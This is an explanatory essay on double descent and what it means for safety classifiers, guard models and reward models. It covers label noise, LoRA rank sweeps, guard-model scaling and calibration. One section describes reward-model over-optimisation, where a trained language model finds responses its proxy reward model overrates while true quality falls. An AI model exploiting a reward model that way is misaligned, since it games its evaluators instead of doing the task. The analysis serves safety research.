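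As the networks get wider, test error falls, rises to a peak where they can barely fit the training labels, and falls again. Adding wrong labels, adding images, or randomly cropping and flipping the images makes the training data harder to fit and moves the peak to wider networks.

Test error can also peak during training, depending on the network's size. In a large network, the error falls, rises as the network begins to fit the wrong labels, and then falls again. In a medium-sized network that barely fits the data by the end of training, the error follows a U-shaped curve, so stopping early is best. In a network too small to fit the data, the error keeps falling. With 10% wrong labels, a large network can finish with a lower error than at its first minimum, so a developer who stops when the error starts to rise may stop too soon.

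For some sizes of transformer, the type of network behind current language models, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences raised the test loss on German-to-English translation. The larger set lowered the loss at most sizes but also moved the peak in test loss to larger models. The effect was milder in convolutional networks, a simpler type of image network, where four times as many images brought no improvement at some sizes.

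The table shows where peaks appeared when training ran to completion.

| Task | Network | Wrong labels added | Peak as size grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, ResNet18 | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional, ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
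| Translation | Transformer | None | Yes | No |

On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the error levels off near the threshold instead of rising, though it did peak for one convolutional network trained with a different optimiser. On two harder tasks, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and translation, the error peaks as model size increases, even without added noise. No network's error peaked over the course of training unless the researchers added wrong labels.

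Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that label noise matters because it makes the task harder for the network to represent. In their thought experiment, a fixed rule changes some of the labels, but the rule is too complicated for the network to learn. A perfect classifier could follow the rule and make no mistakes, but the network could not distinguish the changes from random noise, so the peak in test error would be the same. A small safety classifier could show the same peak if annotators apply a complicated content policy, even with perfect consistency.

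Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs altered to cause mistakes, is relevant to classifiers that face attackers. ResNets trained this way on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images had a prominent peak in their error on altered test images.

### Effective model complexity

To describe all these peaks with one rule, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure T on data from a distribution D:

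EMC(T) = max { n : the average training error of T on n examples from D is at most ε }.

Effective model complexity (EMC) is the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. The procedure includes the network's architecture, the optimiser and the length of training, so EMC rises when a developer enlarges the network or trains it for longer. EMC also depends on the labels, because wrong labels are harder to fit. The hypothesis is that raising EMC lowers the test error when EMC is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, and may raise it when the two are close.

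The definition is useful for safety classifiers because it relies on the training error, which a team can measure, and not on counting parameters.

The hypothesis is imprecise. The researchers say they have no principled way to choose ε, which they set to 0.1, and no formal definition of "well below" or "well above". They also do not fully understand what determines the width of the region between the two. The choice of ε can matter a great deal. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a network that classifies every image correctly has a training error of 5% because it fits none of the wrong labels. With ε at 0.1, that network already counts as fitting the data.

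The hypothesis is also hard to refute because it predicts only that error may rise near the threshold, so a network with no peak is consistent with it. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, add that EMC is often impossible to calculate for large networks, because finding it requires training on ever larger data sets until the network fails to fit them.

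### Why the error falls again

The usual explanation is that a network past the threshold can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find a smooth fit. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting curves through ten points. The curve is jagged with 40 random features and smoother with 4,000, although both curves pass through every point. The length of the weight vector, scaled for the number of features, falls from 695 to 159.

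Some evidence suggests that noise largely determines the fit at the threshold in deep networks too. Nakkiran and colleagues trained groups of five ResNets, giving each network its own random set of wrong labels, and combined the five networks' predictions on each test image by vote. Voting helped most near the threshold. We would expect this if each network's mistakes there depended on its particular wrong labels, since voting cancels mistakes that the networks do not share. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* adds that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible than smaller ones with similar training error.

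*Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (Hubinger, 2019) describes this in terms of training's built-in bias toward simple solutions, which makes no difference at the threshold if only one realistic solution exists there.

In the LessWrong discussion of this argument, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that regularisation acts throughout training, so it should also improve networks at the threshold. A penalty on large weights, for example, is part of the loss that every training step reduces. Hubinger replied that training mainly fits the data, and that its bias towards simplicity matters mostly for choosing among networks that fit equally well, of which there are few at the threshold. Another suggested reply was that the loss penalises confident mistakes so heavily that training reduces them first and simplifies the network only afterwards. Shah answered that a network can avoid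 the heaviest losses long before it fits the training set, by giving each class a probability equal to its frequency.

The results for linear regression suggest that both sides are partly right. Gradient descent without a penalty does determine which exact solution the model reaches, but a well-tuned penalty acts at every model size, as Shah says, and removes the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues trained most of their networks without an explicit penalty, so the peaks in those networks are compatible with Shah's objection. They also found peaks in a convolutional network trained with weight decay, though that penalty may have been too weak to remove them.

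The objection is harder to answer for peaks in training time, because the network would have to memorise the wrong labels in a harmful way and then rearrange its weights to memorise them less harmfully. Shah pointed out that a weight penalty alone cannot do this in some simple networks. In a network with ReLU activations and no bias terms, shrinking every weight by the same factor scales all the outputs equally and changes no predicted class. One possible explanation is that general patterns take longer to learn than individual examples. Nakkiran and colleagues call the mechanism in deep networks an open question.

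### A toy model that stores its training examples

Anthropic researchers built a network small enough to show what changes around a peak. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, used artificial inputs of 10,000 numbers, or features, each of which is zero 99.9% of the time. The network compresses an input x into a few hidden numbers, often only two, and tries to reconstruct it:

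x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With two hidden numbers, we can plot every training example as a point on a plane.

With few training examples, the network places them at the corners of a regular polygon, one example per corner. It has memorised the examples and learned almost nothing about the features they share. With many examples, it arranges five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignores the rest, so it can partly reconstruct any new input that contains one of the five. Between these regimes, the arrangement is messy, and the test loss, averaged over four random training sets, has a clear bump.

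The data has no added label noise, since the correct output is the input. The researchers attribute the bump to the compression, because two numbers cannot represent 10,000 features without error. This is the nonlinear counterpart of a linear regression whose inputs cannot fully predict the label.

The bump was largest with little weight decay. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment, found that weight decay did not change the number of examples at which general features appeared. The network learned them once the training set contained each feature about ten times, though this rule fitted less well in networks with more hidden numbers. Jermyn's replication had the same overall pattern, but its test loss in the middle regime reached about 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original, and neither side could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral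 student, also found the bump with a tenth as many features and with other loss functions.

Jermyn also repeated some training examples. Two or three copies made no difference, but when one example appeared five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored it in place of one of the five general features. Safety data often contain near-copies of the same attack, and a small classifier might also use some of its capacity to store them. This is only an analogy, because the toy model reconstructs its input rather than classifying it.

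### The dispute over the horizontal axis

A double descent curve plots test error against a measure of model size, and critics argue that the choice of measure creates some of the peaks. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar re-examine Belkin and colleagues' experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression, but not those on neural networks.

A decision tree sorts examples into leaves, and more leaves let it fit the data more closely. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree until it could fit the training set, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. The second descent starts exactly where they switched. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment and switched at 50, 100, 200 or 500 leaves, which moved the peak. If the switch comes early enough, there is no peak. Adding leaves alone gives a U-shaped or steadily falling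 test-error curve, and adding trees alone gives a falling one.

For linear regression on random features, the switch is implicit in the mathematics. Once the features outnumber the n examples, the minimum-norm solution is identical to an ordinary least-squares fit on n combinations of the features. Extra features then improve these combinations without increasing their number, much as extra unlabelled data can improve a compressed representation. Alternating between fitting more combinations and adding more features produced several peaks, some at sizes well beyond n.

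Allerbo and Schön object that the measure of complexity in that analysis depends implicitly on test error, so a plot against it could never contain double descent. They propose a measure that does not use the labels of new examples:

FC = 1 − E[cos² θ],

where θ is the angle between a model's feature vectors for two random inputs. If all inputs have parallel feature vectors, the model can only treat them alike, and FC is 0. If the vectors are at right angles, the model can treat each input independently, and FC is 1. A neural network's features change as it learns, so they use the gradient of its output with respect to its weights as the feature vector. They average FC over training, giving more weight to steps that reduce the loss more.

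With this measure, the second descent remains for random features and random forests, which contradicts the earlier analysis. It disappears for neural networks and boosting. In the MNIST network, the second descent begins exactly where Belkin and colleagues switched to random starting weights. The networks after the switch had more parameters but lower complexity, and Allerbo and Schön conclude that the second descent may well be an artefact of the switch.

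They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random starting weights at every size. Test error still had a peak when plotted against the number of hidden units, but not when plotted against FC, so the largest networks learned simpler functions than the mid-sized ones. This changes the explanation of the peak more than its practical importance, because a developer chooses the number of hidden units and cannot set FC directly. An unlucky choice would still give a worse network.

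### A second descent that ends too high

As in linear regression, a network past the peak can still be worse than a small one. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues found a case of this in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026). A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, and it is trained to predict the random noise that has been added to real images. They trained networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on small grey photographs of faces, using a fixed number of noisy versions of each photograph.

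The test loss peaks roughly where the number of parameters equals the number of photographs times the noisy versions of each times the pixels per image. With 2,048 photographs, eight versions of each and 1,024 pixels, that is about 17 million parameters. The same rule applies to the MNIST network, which also has one target for each output on each example.

After the peak, the loss falls again but stays above its earlier minimum, because the many noisy versions come from the same few photographs. A model best predicts the noise in them by memorising the photographs, and large networks come closer to doing this. Smoothness does not help, because training finds a smooth version of the wrong solution. In a simplified model that can be analysed mathematically, the test loss starts to rise when the number of random features is about equal to the number of original samples, long before the peak.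 The second descent goes below the first when each sample has only one noisy version, as it can in ordinary regression, but the harm from reusing samples is already visible with two.

Stopping each network's training when its test loss was lowest removed the peak in test loss, and each increase in network size then improved the result. A separate measure of image quality still showed double descent. The researchers suspect this is because they chose the stopping point by test loss. The experiments cover one data set and networks far smaller than commercial ones.

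The result may not carry over to safety classifiers. A team might also turn one harmful request into dozens of reworded versions, but these share a single label, whereas every noisy photograph has its own target. The result still suggests that a team should count original requests as well as total examples when it estimates how much data its classifier has.

### What a network needs to show a peak

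Test error falls a second time during training only if the network can fit, or nearly fit, its training set. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. The interpolation threshold was at a width of 15. In networks wider than this, test error peaked during training, and so did sensitivity to small input changes, which a later section discusses. Narrower networks had no second descent in 4,000 passes over the training set.

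For double descent to appear, training must also continue for long enough. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger's follow-up post, argued that the effect disappears if developers stop training when validation performance stops improving, as they do in practice. The experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues mostly support this. With the best stopping point, they never saw more data make a network worse. But when they trained ResNets on CIFAR-100 with no added noise, test error still peaked at an intermediate model size, so early stopping does not always remove the effect. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* suggests that early stopping and similar practices may also explain why scaling studies of vision transformers generally find no double descent.

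Finally, the training data must contain something that the network can fit only by distorting its other predictions, such as wrong labels or a pattern beyond its capacity. The clean CIFAR-10 results show that an ordinary task may not be hard enough. Xue and colleagues, cited in Gu's *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), argue that test error can rise again at the largest model sizes when label noise is heavy. A team with poor labels therefore cannot assume that the largest classifier is the safest.

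The safety classifiers most similar to the networks in these experiments are small neural networks trained from scratch on a language model's activations. The largest such probe in Wu and Wei's study was close to the threshold that the MNIST rule gives for a single output, and it showed no visible peak. However, we can't tell from its parameter count whether it fitted its training labels, which were mostly clean. A stronger test would train probes of many closely spaced sizes on deliberately corrupted labels until their training error stopped falling, and record the training and test error at each size.

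## Fine-tuned guard models and reward models

Unlike the networks in the previous section, which started from random weights, guard models and reward models start from a pretrained language model. Developers also often train them on each labeled example only once or twice. Both differences weaken the analogy with linear regression.

### Many parameters, few passes

A classifier with 7 billion parameters and 100,000 training labels has 70,000 parameters per label. In the experiments on handwritten digits, the threshold for a single output was about one parameter per label, so by this count the classifier is far past any threshold. Real systems are too, with about 500 parameters per training example in the smallest Qwen3Guard model and about 6,700 in the largest. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of forum answers, and even their smallest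 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 100 parameters per pair.

The parameter count only shows that such a model could fit its labels, and whether it does depends on how long training lasts. In a single pass, each label contributes to only one small weight update, so training does not repeatedly adjust the model until it reproduces a wrong label. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tracks a reward model trained on Anthropic's public preference data. During the first pass, the model performs almost equally well on the training and validation sets, which suggests that it has memorised little. Effective model complexity depends on the training procedure as well as the network, so by this measure a huge model may still be below its threshold after one pass.

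Pretraining also matters, because gradient descent in linear regression ends at the exact solution nearest to its starting weights. Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, works out what a good start does to the peak. Suppose the starting weights miss the true ones by a vector with squared length δ², and training can change the weights only along k random directions out of p. With n examples and noise variance σ², the expected excess error is

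v + (σ² + v)·k/(n − k − 1), where v = δ²(1 − k/p),

for k below n − 1. The quantity v is the starting error that lies outside the trainable directions. Training cannot correct it, and it acts as extra noise. The second term is the familiar one for regression below the threshold, and it still grows without limit as k approaches n.

A good pretrained starting point therefore leaves the peak in place but changes which end of the curve has the lowest error. With p = 2,000, n = 200, σ² = 1 and δ² = 0.25, the excess error is 0.25 with no training, 1.49 with 100 trainable directions and 0.34 with all 2,000, so the second descent ends above the starting error. With δ² = 4, the same three errors are 4, 8.65 and 3.71, and the largest model is best. Training all 2,000 directions beats no training only when δ² is above about 1.11, so the case for changing the pretrained model as little as possible is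 stronger when it already suits the task.

Some guards leave the language model unchanged. *PGuard* (2026) trains only an added module that reads a frozen model's activations, so only the module's parameters count toward its ratio of parameters to labels. Results on probes apply to it more directly than results on fine-tuning do.

### LoRA as a capacity dial

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets a developer choose how many parameters to train. Each weight matrix W in a language model turns a list of d numbers into a list of p numbers. Full fine-tuning adjusts all p × d weights. LoRA freezes W and adds a product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

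Wx + BAx,

where A has r rows and d columns, and B has p rows and r columns. The number r is the rank. Training adjusts r(p + d) weights, and because B starts at zero, the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. For a square matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 12.8 million weights, LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 7,168, and LoRA at rank 64 adjusts about 459,000.

Ma varied the adapter rank to look for double descent in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model the same size as many guard models. The task was to sort 5,000 news items from the AG News collection into four topics, after Ma gave 20% of the training items a wrong topic. The adapters changed the attention matrices in the model's last six blocks, and training made 20 passes through the data. Ma compared each rank with full fine-tuning of the same matrices, using the same three random draws of data and noise.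 Test loss in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct topic.

| Rank | Trained weights, relative to full fine-tuning | Training labels fitted | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (output layer only) | 0 | 80.3% | 0.494 | 85.4% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 80.7% | 0.483 | 85.8% |
| 8 | 0.007 | 89.8% | 0.502 | 83.3% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 100% | 0.538 | 83.0% |
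| 448 | 0.42 | 100% | 0.480 | 86.0% |
| 1,075 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.457 | 87.0% |
| 1,792 | 1.67 | 100% | 0.438 | 87.8% |
| 3,584 | 3.33 | 100% | 0.455 | 87.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 100% | 0.422 | 87.2% |

These results show double descent in a fine-tuned language model. At rank 1 the model matches about 80% of the training labels, as a perfect classifier would, because a fifth of the labels are wrong. Test loss is highest at rank 64, the lowest tested rank at which the model fits every training label, and the model makes about 20% more test errors there than at rank 1. Both measures improve at higher ranks, and from rank 448 on they are better than at rank 1. The rise in loss is larger than the variation between runs. The loss exceeds that of full fine-tuning by 0.053 to 0.076 at rank 1 and by 0.102 to 0.126 at rank 64. But Ma tested no rank between 8 and 64 or between 64 and 448, so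 the true peak could be higher than the table shows and some distance from rank 64.

Full fine-tuning has a lower test loss than every adapter, including those that train more weights, but adapters are more accurate from rank 1,400 upward. The second descent is of limited use to a developer who chose LoRA to save memory, because an adapter that performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning needs about as much memory.

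Counting parameters would not have located this peak. The rule from the digit experiments (examples times outputs) puts the threshold at 20,000 trainable parameters, but the adapter at rank 64 and its output layer have about 5.9 million. One reason is that an adapter uses little of its nominal capacity. Ma measured the stable rank of the change in the weights, which is roughly the number of directions in which the weights change substantially. It was 1.5 at rank 64 and 3.1 at rank 3,584, compared with 15 for full fine-tuning.

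### What moves the peak, and what shrinks it

Most of Ma's other experiments used small image-recognition models pretrained on a large set of photographs. The main one is DeiT-Tiny, with 5.7 million parameters, which Ma fine-tuned on 5,000 images from CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels. Test loss rises from 1.57 at rank 1 to 2.10 at rank 64, and accuracy drops from 60.4% to 53.9%. This rise occurs at the ranks where the model becomes able to fit its training labels. Loss falls again at higher ranks, but it is still 1.95 at rank 768, four times the model's width. Here the smallest adapter performs better than all the larger ones and better than full fine-tuning of the same matrices.

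With the original labels, the loss on the same images rises gently from 1.19 to 1.52 and doesn't come back down within the ranks tested, while accuracy changes by less than two points. With human-annotated labels, about 40% of which are wrong, the loss rises more steeply than with 20% random errors.

The peak also depends on training time, moving from rank 64 after 40 passes to rank 32 after 80. After 20 passes, the loss rises with rank because the low-rank models have not yet fitted their labels. When Ma used 1,000 clean validation images to choose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point separately for each rank, the rise in loss shrank from 0.53 to 0.16. Every selected model had stopped training before it fitted its labels, and the high-rank models had stopped after only three or four passes. Weight decay alone did not remove the peak at any of the three strengths Ma tried.

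GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, behaves differently on the news task. Its test loss rises from 0.46 at rank 8 to 0.75 at rank 768, and its accuracy falls from 89.4% to 80.5%. The model fits 99% of the training labels only at the highest rank, so the sweep ends about where a second descent might begin. The GPT-2 results alone would suggest that more capacity always hurts.

A company that fine-tunes a guard model for its own content policy might train it under conditions close to those in these experiments. It may have a few thousand labels, some of them wrong, and may use a common LoRA rank, between 8 and 64. If it trains for many passes without a clean validation set, the model could end up near the peak. The results apply less to Qwen3Guard and other models with a million or more training examples, where fitting every label would take far more capacity or training.

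The kind of label noise also differs. Ma assigned the wrong topics at random, so a model could reproduce them only by memorising each one. Wrong safety labels tend to follow a pattern. If annotators consistently misjudge medical questions, a guard model can learn the mistake as a rule and will then misjudge those questions whatever its capacity.

### Guard models in several sizes

No published study appears to trace a guard model or a reward model through its interpolation threshold. The nearest evidence is the scores of guard models that developers release in several sizes. Most developers report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the model flags) and runs from 0 to 100. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these averages:

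| Test data | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English responses | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Chinese responses | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Multilingual prompts | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| Multilingual responses | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |

Scores improve from the smallest model to the 4-billion-parameter model in every row. From 4 to 8 billion parameters, they improve in four rows and worsen by half a point or less in two. These averages are somewhat inflated because, for each benchmark, the team counted "controversial" verdicts as either safe or unsafe, whichever gave the better score.

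Whether controversial content counts as safe or unsafe can reverse the trend with model size. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports both settings for the same three models on multilingual data. From smallest to largest, the models score 82.6, 86.8 and 87.1 when controversial content counts as safe, and 79.9, 79.6 and 78.9 when it counts as unsafe. The larger models probably label more of the borderline cases controversial, while the test labels mark those cases as safe. A loss of ability is a less likely explanation, because scores rise with size under the first setting.

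Other families also show small or uneven gains:

- *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 90.9 with 0.8 billion parameters and 92.1 with 4 billion.
- *UniGuard* (2026), which builds on the Qwen3Guard models, finds only marginal gains from larger ones, and its 8-billion version does not consistently beat its 4-billion version.
- In *GuardReasoner* (2025), larger models and more training data both improve the detection of harmful prompts.
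- *Poly-Guard* (2025) finds two reversals. Llama Guard 3 scores higher on average with 1 billion parameters than with 8 billion, and Granite Guardian scores higher with 3 billion than with 5 billion.

If a larger model were at the double descent peak, we would expect it to do worse than a smaller one. But that result is weak evidence of a peak, because models in a family can differ in their base model and training data as well as in size. Double descent also doesn't easily explain the result, because an 8-billion-parameter model should be further past the interpolation threshold than a 1-billion-parameter model trained on similar data.

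More training data generally helps. In *Libra* (2025), the accuracy of a Chinese guard model rises from 83.5% to 86.5% as synthetic training data is added. In *TRACE*, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2.80 million examples outperforms the one trained on 1.19 million. Different teams made those two data sets, so the difference may come from label quality as well as quantity.

### Why three sizes are not enough

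Ma's results show how easily a test of a few widely spaced sizes can miss a peak. If Ma had tested Qwen2.5-7B only at ranks 1, 448 and 1,792, the test loss would have fallen steadily from 0.483 to 0.480 to 0.438, and the test would have missed the peak at rank 64. Qwen3Guard's sizes are also widely spaced, with the middle model nearly seven times as large as the smallest. In the linear regression with 100 weights, the fit was worse than useless only between 75 and 125 examples, a range of less than a factor of two.

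Three model sizes are also too few to confirm a peak. The 0.2-point drop on Chinese responses is smaller than the sampling error of a typical test. A model with 87% accuracy on 2,000 examples, for instance, has a standard error of about 0.75 points. As with probes, a better base model can also hide a peak.

The published scores don't include training error, so they can't show whether the three Qwen3Guard models are past the interpolation threshold. If all three fitted their training labels, all three would be past it, and any peak would have to be at a smaller size than the team trained. If none did, all three would be below it.

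The labels are noisy enough for the question to matter. The Qwen Team compared the labels its language models had voted on with a small set of human labels and found an F1 above 0.9, which could still leave many errors among 1.19 million examples. The team then split the data in half, trained models on each half and used them to correct the labels in the other. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average scores by 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the errors it removed had been lowering its scores slightly. Test labels also contain mistakes. *GuardReasoner* had three annotators re-examine cases that its model had apparently got wrong, and the model scored higher on the corrected labels.

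### How often annotators disagree

Preference data are noisier than safety labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that its annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Suppose every comparison has a majority answer and each annotator independently gives it with the same probability q. Two annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.73 when q is about 0.84. About one label in six would then go against the majority, which is close to the 20% of wrong labels that produced a clear peak in Ma's experiments.

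Real disagreement is less uniform, because some pairs of responses are nearly tied and others are easy. A label on a nearly tied pair carries little information, but a reward model that fits all its comparisons has to reproduce that label too, which it can do only by memorising it.

### Reward models with more data and more parameters

Early measurements showed steady gains in reward model accuracy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. The largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, was nearly as accurate as a single human annotator.

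*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. Because the gold model could score any response, they could check what happened when another model optimised its responses for a proxy's score. Results improved smoothly as the proxies got larger. They also improved with more comparisons, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

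*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats this design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers generate up to 8,192 responses to a prompt, select the one the proxy scores highest, and record how much the gold score improves. At the best number of responses, the gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explains 99% of the variation in gain between training sets with noiseless labels and 95% when a third of the labels are flipped.

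The smooth curve is weak evidence against a peak, because the proxies probably never came near their interpolation thresholds. Each made one pass through its data in batches of 600 comparisons, so the proxy with 600 comparisons took a single training step and the one with 300,000 took 500. A single small step cannot make a model reproduce 600 noisy labels. The curve shows how reward models behave under ordinary training, which is far from the conditions that produce a peak.

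The much larger sweep by Wang and colleagues gave less smooth results. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass on pairs of answers from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites, treating the answer with more votes as preferred. On tests with deliberately flawed responses, the loss falls steadily with more data at every model size. On two hard tests of coding and scientific knowledge, the loss rises with more data for the 7-billion-parameter model but falls for the 72-billion-parameter model. On tests of subjective preference, the loss quickly levels off or rises at all sizes.

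The loss rises with more data only on test data from outside the forum used for training. This resembles sample-wise double descent, but a threshold effect should also appear on new pairs from the same forum, where accuracy keeps improving with more data. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style, which fits the results better. With more training, their models rely less on the length of an answer, whereas some of the test annotators favour long answers.

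Adding poor data may bring no benefit. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on nearly every popular public preference data set, separately and combined, and none of these models beat one trained on a carefully selected mixture.

### What happens on the second pass

The clearest evidence that fitting their labels can harm reward models comes from training them for longer. The InstructGPT researchers trained their reward model for a single pass over the data because further passes quickly overfitted it and visibly worsened its validation loss. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* finds that after the first pass, performance keeps improving on the training data but stalls or declines slightly on the test data. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second pass over the same data and attributes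 it to memorisation. The model's developers instead trained in two stages on different data, first on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then on about 350,000 better ones.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023), however, trained reward models for five passes over the data and found no significant drop in accuracy. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), one pass is still common, but several recent projects got strong results with two or more.

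A decline on the second pass could be the start of a double-descent peak in error over training time, or ordinary overfitting. The two differ only in whether the error falls again with further training, and these teams had good reason to stop training. The image networks that recovered did so in runs of up to 4,000 passes, which would be too expensive for a large reward model.

### Over-optimisation is a different failure

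Gao, Schulman and Hilton mainly studied what happens when a developer trains another language model to score well on a finished reward model, the proxy. The proxy's score rises, and at first the gold score does too, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model has moved from the original. Beyond some point, the gold score falls while the proxy's score continues to rise, because the optimised model has found responses that the proxy overrates.

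The over-optimisation curve has a single turning point and describes one fixed reward model under increasing optimisation pressure, whereas double descent compares reward models with different capacities or amounts of training. Over-optimisation can therefore affect a reward model of any size, on either side of its interpolation threshold. The two problems could still compound each other, because there would be more responses to exploit if the reward model had large errors from memorised labels.

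A more accurate reward model can be worse to train with. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that read two stories and write down which is better. Some gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. The reasoning reward models were more accurate on held-out stories at every size. But training with the verdict-only reward models produced better story-writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by a separate 32-billion-parameter judge.

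When the judge and the writer both had 4 billion parameters, the writer's rating peaked at 961 with the plain judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. With the reasoning judge, it fell to 501 by the end of training. Partly trained reasoning judges were less accurate than fully trained ones but sometimes produced better writers. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the difference in ratings. The 32-billion-parameter judge is also imperfect, agreeing with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

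Double descent appears in error on held-out data, and the reasoning judges did best on that measure. A team that chose its reward model by held-out error would have avoided any peak, but could still have chosen the one that trains the worse model.

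## Calibration, unfamiliar inputs and input sensitivity near the threshold

Test error and AUROC are averages over a set of examples. Two classifiers with the same average can differ in how reliable their confidence is, how they handle unfamiliar inputs, how much a small edit to the input changes their score, and whether retraining would reverse their decisions. Any of these could be worst near the interpolation threshold, even if average error does not peak there.

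### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match real frequencies, so that 90% of the requests it scores at 0.9 are harmful. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) defines the calibration error at a score p as p minus the share of inputs with that score that are actually positive. If p is above 0.5 and the error is positive, the classifier is overconfident. The paper cites an image network with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%.

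A logistic classifier's confidence depends on the length of its weight vector, but its accuracy and AUROC do not. An input scored at 0.75 has odds of 3 to 1. Doubling every weight squares the odds, which raises the score to 0.9, and multiplying the weights by ten gives odds of 59,049 to 1. The order of the inputs stays the same. On separable data, the weights grow for as long as training continues, so almost every score ends up near 0 or 1. In the earlier example with 10% of labels flipped, an unpenalised probe at its interpolation threshold misclassifies about 29% of requests, and with enough training it would give nearly all requests, including those it misclassifies, scores near 0 or 1.

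For Gaussian inputs with labels from a logistic model, Bai and colleagues calculate the actual share of positives among inputs scored at p:

E[σ((‖w\*‖/‖ŵ‖) cos θ · log(p/(1 − p)) + ‖w\*‖ sin θ · Z)].

Here w\* is the vector of true weights, ŵ is the vector of fitted weights, θ is the angle between them, and Z is a standard Gaussian variable. If the fitted weights point in exactly the right direction but are five times too long, the classifier is as accurate as possible, yet only 71% of the inputs it scores at 0.99 are positive. As the weights grow without limit, the share of positives among inputs scored at any fixed level p approaches one half.

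*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) calculates how calibration changes across the threshold for logistic regression on random features. The labels are so noisy that even a classifier with the true probabilities would be wrong 33% of the time. With almost no penalty on the weights, calibration is worst at the threshold, where only half of the inputs scored at 0.75 are positive, and it improves with more features. This is probably because larger classifiers separate the training data with wider margins, so a tiny penalty is enough to keep their weights small.

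A penalty tuned for accuracy removes the peak in test error but leaves the peak in calibration error. A team that chose its penalty by accuracy could see no double descent in its test error and still have a badly overconfident classifier near the threshold. Tuning the penalty to minimise test loss gives better calibration, although the classifier goes from overconfident to underconfident as features are added.

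Temperature scaling is a simple remedy that divides every score by one constant, chosen to minimise the loss on validation data, before the logistic function turns the scores into probabilities. In the model of Clarté and colleagues, this reduces the calibration error to about 0.1% and removes its peak. But a single constant cannot correct the differences in actual risk between inputs given the same confidence, and this variation still rises near the threshold.

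Miscalibration matters when a system uses the probability itself. For example, if a team sends every request scored between 0.2 and 0.8 to a human reviewer, an overconfident classifier will leave the reviewer with very few requests. Miscalibration does not matter if the team sets its cut-off by the share of harmless conversations flagged, as Alfano and colleagues do, because temperature scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

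Overconfidence also does not reliably indicate that a classifier is near its interpolation threshold. Bai and colleagues prove that unpenalised logistic regression is overconfident even with far more examples than weights, by an amount roughly proportional to the number of weights per example. The evidence for a peak at the threshold comes from theory and synthetic data, so a peak in text safety classifiers remains a prediction.

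### Unfamiliar inputs

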